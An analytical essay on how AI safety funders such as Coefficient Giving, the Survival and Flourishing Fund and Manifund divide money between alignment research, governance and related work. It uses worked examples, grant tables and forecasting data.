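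This has already happened in the press. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a "small army" of effective altruists, backed by technology billionaires, who were dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It also reports that some observers considered the movement a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday. Green-Lowe wrote that some organisations tried to look like ordinary think tanks to avoid such attacks. He thought this was a mistake because people would either find out and trust them less, or never realise that these organisations were the ones to call in an AI emergency.

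Staff at the Center for AI Policy saw journalists become friendlier over time. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* gives the centre and similar groups some of the credit. Someone who read a draft suggested a simpler reason, that journalists had realised the AI industry had more influence in Washington and had begun to investigate that instead.

Muehlhauser's 2021 essay predates these attacks, but it contains a partial answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy was paying for a single movement. He wrote that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, didn't share its focus on the long-term future. That is some evidence that it didn't fund only people who shared its views, but grantees may still avoid disagreeing with the organisation that pays them. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had itself warned that its way of working could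 leave decisions to a closed circle of people who reinforced one another's views.

More recently, the funder has responded by trying to bring in other donors, which was one reason it gave for becoming Coefficient Giving. New donors would help most if they chose their own grants, because a critic could still describe ten donors who follow the same adviser as one network. In May 2026, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers said that some good organisations were short of money partly because they wanted a wider range of funders, and money from sources other than Coefficient Giving was harder to find.

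## How is the money divided between the kinds of work?

A funder of both alignment research and policy advice has to decide how much to give each. The textbook rule is to keep moving money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, until it would do equal good everywhere. In *Cost-Effectiveness*, Coefficient Giving gives this as the aim when advising donors how to divide money between its funds.

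### The rule, with numbers

Suppose a funder has $100 million for technical research and governance, and that quadrupling the money for either one doubles the good it does:

good done = 30√T + 20√G

T and G are the amounts for technical research and governance, in millions of dollars. The table shows what different splits would achieve.

| Technical research | Governance | Good from the next $1 million of technical research | Good from the next $1 million of governance | Total good |
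|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 1.5 | 20 | 300 |
| $90 million | $10 million | 1.6 | 3.1 | 348 |
| $69 million | $31 million | 1.8 | 1.8 | 361 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 2.1 | 1.4 | 354 |

The best split is 69 to 31, where the next million does the same good whichever kind of work gets it. But an equal split does only 2% less good in total, and a 90 to 10 split does under 4% less. For a funder with returns like these, the exact proportions matter fairly little as long as both kinds of work get some money.

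Misjudging how productive the work is leads to a larger loss. If governance is three times as productive as the funder thinks, its best share is 80%, and a funder who gave it 31% achieves 13% less than it could have. If governance work does more harm than good, its best share is zero.

Funders can partly set aside the size of the risk when dividing money between kinds of work. If technical research and governance each remove some percentage of the same risk, doubling the estimate of the risk doubles the value of both and leaves the best split unchanged. Two grantmakers who put the risk at 1% and 0.01% might disagree about whether to spend $100 million on AI safety, yet agree on how to divide it. Risk estimates do affect the split when the kinds of work address different dangers, for instance if a funder thinks governance helps mostly against misuse and alignment research mostly against loss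 of control. Timelines can also change the best split.

### Why the rule is hard to apply

Coefficient Giving compares global health grants using a common unit, the benefit of giving $1 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000 units, and the funding bar is about 2,000 units per dollar, or one year of healthy life for every $50. In one example, a team asks for $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimate the chance that regulators approve the scanner, use it and then get lead out of the market. From this they calculate an expected 23,000 years of healthy life, at about $15 each, so the grant easily clears the bar.

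Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes these rough models. In November 2025, the funder released the guide its staff use, with templates and worked samples. The guide is for global health and wellbeing, according to the title of its announcement, *How Open Phil uses back-of-the-envelope calculations for GHW* (2025). There doesn't seem to be a public equivalent for AI.

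The method can be extended to AI, but it doesn't help much with dividing the money. At $50 per year of life, the hypothetical $2 million test for hidden abilities would have to save 40,000 years of life. The sceptical grantmaker estimated 288,000 and the worried one 28.8 million, so both would fund it. But they can't tell from these estimates whether the test is better than a grant of the same size to a think tank. To compare the two, they would have to trust their guesses about whether researchers can build the test and whether companies will use it, as well as similar guesses about the think tank. If each of the two guesses about the test could be off by a factor of two, the estimate of its value could be off by a factor of four, even before counting the uncertainty about the think tank.

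People who know the field disagree by large factors about the relative value of different kinds of AI grant. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a survey that asked respondents to compare these values. One reader thought a person who knows how government works, even without special connections, was worth more than ten of the governance researchers the survey described, and valued those researchers at less than half the survey's median. Another was surprised that respondents had rated a United Nations think tank on AI so far below an American one.

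### Open Philanthropy's funding bar

Open Philanthropy ranked its grants instead of measuring them. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist grants, meaning those intended mainly to protect the long-term future, which included its AI work. FTX had collapsed, so applicants had lost another large funder, and the price of Meta's shares had fallen. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how the funder then chose a higher bar:

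1. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants their teams had made in the previous 18 months. If the funder could make only one of two grants, the one it would make ranked higher. They sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant separately from the next.
2. Karnofsky merged the lists into one, mostly deferring to the team leads, and some grants by FTX's funders went into the exercise as well.
3. Staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With investments growing 5% a year after inflation, that is about 8% of the starting capital a year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50.
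4. They cut the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

They decided to fund anything at least as good as the tier 4 grants, and to fund tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months had gone to grants in tier 4 or above, and about 70% to tier 5 or above. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of that money would have passed the new bar.

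A single ranking applies the textbook rule without putting a number on anything. If every team stops at the same line in the ranking, the last grant each team makes is about equally good, and that line also determines the split between kinds of work. The weak point is merging the teams' lists. A team lead can compare two interpretability grants, but ranking an alignment project against a pandemic project depended on the judgement of the few people who could see both lists. A ranking of past grants also omits work that nobody on the staff was looking for.

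Karnofsky agreed that in theory the bar for grants should come from estimates of value per dollar, perhaps measured by how much each grant lowers the chance of existential catastrophe. He had seen several attempts at such estimates and tried making them himself, but never trusted the results enough to let them override his informal judgement. So staff based the bar on the budget, choosing a level at which spending could roughly double before it would use up the money within about 20 years. Two years later, when AI timelines seemed shorter, Open Philanthropy said that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster was a central and open question.

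### How well do grantmakers predict their own grants?

Staff do estimate probabilities for narrower questions. When they recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses 2,850 of these predictions from all of Open Philanthropy's causes. By March 2022, 1,345 were due, and staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false.

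The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events staff thought 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The exceptions were events they thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them. In a follow-up comment, Prieto reported further weak evidence of overconfidence.

Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3²) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, and untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on a different set of questions.

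When about half of the events happen, the score has three parts:

Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − resolution

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. It can reach 0.25, and the staff's was 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal piles, one in which 69% come true and one in which 31% do. That is a modest ability to tell grants apart. Resolution matters more than calibration for dividing money, because a grantmaker who gives every project a 50% chance of success may be perfectly calibrated and still not know which to fund.

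Staff usually spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, so they could probably do better with more time, though Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth it. The figures may overstate how well they did, because staff generally scored their own predictions and hundreds that were due had no result yet.

Most of the published examples are about milestones, such as whether a grantee will hire analysts or whether the funder will want to renew the grant. They test the early steps of a theory of change and can't show whether alignment research beats policy work. Prieto also gave no separate results for AI. The grants that matter most may be hard to spot in advance. Berger recalls that some of the funder's most successful early grants, including the one to MATS, didn't look especially promising when it made them.

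### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several people to draw the return curves by hand, and a computer then divides the money. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed this method, called the S-process (S for "simulation"). According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the funders in each round agree on six recommenders, who read the applications and meet several times. For each application, a recommender enters how valuable the first dollar would be, the most money the applicant could use, and how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls between those two points.

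A simplified version with three recommenders, each with $100,000 to give, shows how this differs from a committee. The applicants are a researcher with an unusual theory of alignment and a policy institute. The recommenders enter these values for the first dollar, and each value falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million:

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
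| Policy institute | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The program lets each recommender in turn assign the next $10,000 to whatever is highest on their own curves, counting the money that others have already assigned. Ana gives her $100,000 to the theorist, because even the last dollar there is worth 9 to her. Ben and Chloe give their combined $200,000 to the institute. A committee that averaged the scores would give the institute all $300,000, because even after that, the average score for another dollar to the institute would be 4.2, higher than for the first dollar to the theorist.

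The process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody quite likes, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This suits a hits-based approach. Recommenders also can't gain influence by inflating all their scores. If Ana multiplied hers by ten, nothing would change, because she would still have only $100,000. She could, however, gain by marking down a project that she expects Ben to pay for anyway.

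One enthusiast can direct money to work that the others consider harmful. If Ben and Chloe gave the theorist a zero because they thought the work would help companies build stronger models, the program in this example would treat their zeros the same as indifference. In the real process, recommenders can revise their curves after discussion, and funders can overrule the result in either direction.

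Whoever picks the recommenders also largely determines how the money is split. If Ana were replaced by someone with Ben's preferences, the theorist would get nothing. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran separate tracks for fairness and freedom alongside its main one. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists some of the recommenders for each track, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. The S-process has been spreading to other funders' money. EA Funds planned to give out up to three-quarters of what was left in its Long-Term Future Fund, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

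### Regranting

Manifund uses regranting instead of an algorithm. A donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who decides alone where it goes. Manifund posts the proposals and decisions publicly, and a project can receive its money within days.

Projects on Manifund raised about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient Giving published a similar number of AI grants that year, but they averaged about $1.8 million. Smaller grants justify less checking. An investigation that takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour costs $2,000, which is about 8% of the average Manifund grant and 0.1% of the average Coefficient Giving grant. A regrantor who already knows the applicant can skip most of that investigation, but knowing applicants also makes it easier to fund friends, which is a good reason to publish the decisions.

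Like the S-process, regranting has no target for how much money goes to technical research or governance. The split depends on who the regrantors are and whom they know.

### What Coefficient Giving's grants add up to

Coefficient Giving publishes no breakdown of its AI grants by kind of work, so the table below classifies thirteen awards from 2025, each of at least $1 million. The amounts come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, Open Philanthropy's list, and Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's notices. The table counts each award in full in the year the funder made it, even if the money lasts three years, and classifies it by the main purpose given in the notice. Studies of what AI systems can do count as measurement.

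| Recipient | Amount, in millions | Counted as | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research team | $28.7 | Technical research | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 | Governance | Good Ventures |
| Center for a New American Security | $8.3 | Governance | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach | $6.7 | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |
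| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 | Governance | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | $4.1 | Measurement | Longterm Wiki |
| UC Berkeley, hacking benchmark | $3.4 | Measurement | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | $3.0 | Governance | Good Ventures |
| ERA fellowships | $2.3 | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |
| Palisade Research | $2.1 | Measurement | Longterm Wiki |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1.6 | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |
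| ARENA training programme | $1.0 | Capacity building | Longterm Wiki |

These come to about $104 million, a quarter of the $409 million that the two relevant funds published for the year. Of that $104 million, capacity building gets 36%, technical research 28%, governance 27% and measurement 9%.

That can't be the split for the whole year, because the sample misses most of what the technical team spent. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, which would be about 37% of the published total. If the remaining $259 million went to the other three kinds of work in the same proportions as in the table, the whole split would be roughly:

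- 35% technical research
- 30% capacity building
- 25% governance
- 10% measurement

These figures are rounded to the nearest five percentage points, and even that may be too precise. One rough check on the governance share is Green-Lowe's remark that $600,000 was about half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance budget. That implies a budget of about $120 million, or a share of 29%.

The counting rule can change the answer more than any of this. FAR.AI's $28.7 million also pays for a governance team. The technical team also funds benchmarks, and if a third of its 2025 money went to benchmarks, technical research would fall to about 25% and measurement would rise to about 20%. The total excludes the separate Forecasting Fund's grants and most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs for other donors. Coefficient Giving generally leaves that money out of its database so as not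 to take credit for other donors' gifts. In 2024, other donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed across all causes. Open Philanthropy itself called the database an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work.

### A plan, or the sum of the teams?

Recent changes in the technical budget suggest that the split depends a good deal on hiring. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and its technical team gave at least three times as much the next year. The funder later thought it had spent too slowly, partly because the results of its past technical grants had disappointed it and it was slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive. Spending more as research becomes more productive follows the textbook rule, though here the increase came late. The funder also blamed its trouble hiring qualified senior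 people. Ajeya Cotra, who had run the technical grants, moved to other work in 2024, a search for an experienced outsider failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year.

If returns diminish as in the example with square roots, tripling a budget lowers the value of the next dollar by about 42%. So if the 2025 budget was right and the research itself had become no more productive, the last dollar spent in 2024 did about 1.7 times as much good as it needed to, and the funder should have moved money into the research sooner. The delay is clearer in information security, which includes stopping thieves from stealing AI models. The funder recognised early that this work was important, but for years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it, and the funder later thought it had probably been too slow to hire for it.

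Some of the division also appears to be planned. The 2023 ranking put all the longtermist teams on one scale. Coefficient Giving closed its request for governance proposals so that staff could spend time on active grantmaking, but it still expected to give more to governance in 2026, according to the notice copied by Longterm Wiki.

This evidence suggests that the split mostly reflects what separate teams found worth funding, with the leadership stepping in when one of them fell behind. That isn't necessarily bad, because getting the proportions moderately wrong does little harm if the curves resemble those in the example. But it does mean that the 35% and the 25% are not reliable guides to what the funder thinks technical research and governance deserve. An easy test would be to give each team lead the three best proposals that another team turned down and ask whether they are better than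 the weakest grants in the lead's own portfolio.

### Is staff time really the limit?

In May 2026, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff wrote that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the funder hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually stay unspent for another year.

A commenter who had sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this confusing. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which trains journalists. The fund's temporary hires move millions of dollars to groups like these within a month or two, on the common-sense view that the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that either this work is easy enough for Coefficient Giving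 to do too, or it is so hard that the fund is doing harm.

The grantmaker wouldn't discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to pass the funding bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
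- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or an expansion.

Only the last two problems are about staff, and even those could be partly solved without hiring, for instance by letting grantees who have hit agreed milestones draw an extra 25% without a new investigation. The grantmaker's better argument was that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, not on answering applications.

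How carefully a funder should check each grant depends on how much good unspent money can do later. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,500 hours a year and $150 million to give in grants of $1 million. Spending 50 hours on each grant, they can make 30 grants that do one unit of good apiece, with $120 million left over. Spending 10 hours on each, they can make all 150, but the average grant does only 0.6 units because more bad ones get through. The quick method produces 90 units this year, while the careful method produces 30 plus whatever the leftover money does later. If that money keeps more than half its value, the careful method does more good. If transformative AI is close, or the backlog of grants never shrinks, the funder should investigate less and spend the money now. Many at Coefficient Giving seem to expect transformative AI within a few years, which is a reason for them to do the same.

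Commenters also doubted that the shortage of candidates was as bad as it sounded. One had heard that the funder wanted about six years of experience. The grantmaker disagreed and named four people hired during or soon after university, but another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The grantmaker added that the funder can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers, which is a different limit from a lack of bright applicants.

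### One funder's judgement

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money expected for 2026, so it can decide by itself whether a line of work exists. Its choices also depend on the couple who fund it. When Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

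Having more funders would make it less likely that a good project goes unfunded. If each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, three who judge independently will all reject it less than 1% of the time. But having more funders would also make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each of the three has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. So independent funders are most useful for projects whose worst result is wasted money, such as most research, and riskier for a political campaign that could discredit everyone else's campaigns.

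Several of the funders draw partly on Moskovitz's money, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Shared money matters less where the recommenders choose for themselves, as in the S-process, than it would if one person made the final list. EA Funds argues that early-stage projects need many more evaluators and organisations as well as more funders. After its first full year of seeking other donors, Open Philanthropy replied that it was becoming less accurate to see it as a single funder making decisions from the top, because each partner has its own priorities. That is true of the partners' money, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving still expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone.

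### Reasons that stay private

Outsiders usually learn little about why a funder approved a grant. Good Ventures describes its $11.5 million grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as general support over two years and lists the institute's subjects. The description omits what the funder expected to happen and what would count as failure, although staff may well have written predictions about both.

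The 2023 bar drew the same complaint. Karnofsky published the share of past grant money that would have met the bar but not the tiers, because the bar only made sense to people who knew the grants in each tier. A reader who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said uncertainty about the bar made the organisation more hesitant to start projects that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams than projects GiveWell might fund. He added that he could criticise the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy only because it published its evaluations, and that other funders started looking at the gap afterwards.

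Other readers defended the secrecy. They argued that people would take a tier as a rating of the whole organisation when it rated only one grant, and that staff had compiled the list so quickly that a grant could easily be a tier too high or too low. One reader estimated that asking for permission would mean contacting over 100 grantees, some of whom would dispute their tier. Staff from several organisations, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, said they would be happy for others to see their tier. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship made the same offer, then withdrew it because he didn't trust readers to interpret the numbers correctly.

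Several readers suggested telling each grantee its own tier in private, which would avoid most of these problems. The funder could also inform the public by publishing the predictions attached to a random sample of AI grants once those predictions come due, with names removed where necessary. Prieto's analysis shows that the data existed as of 2022. Outsiders would learn more about whether the grants are working from a yearly sample of 50 than from another few hundred notices of general support.
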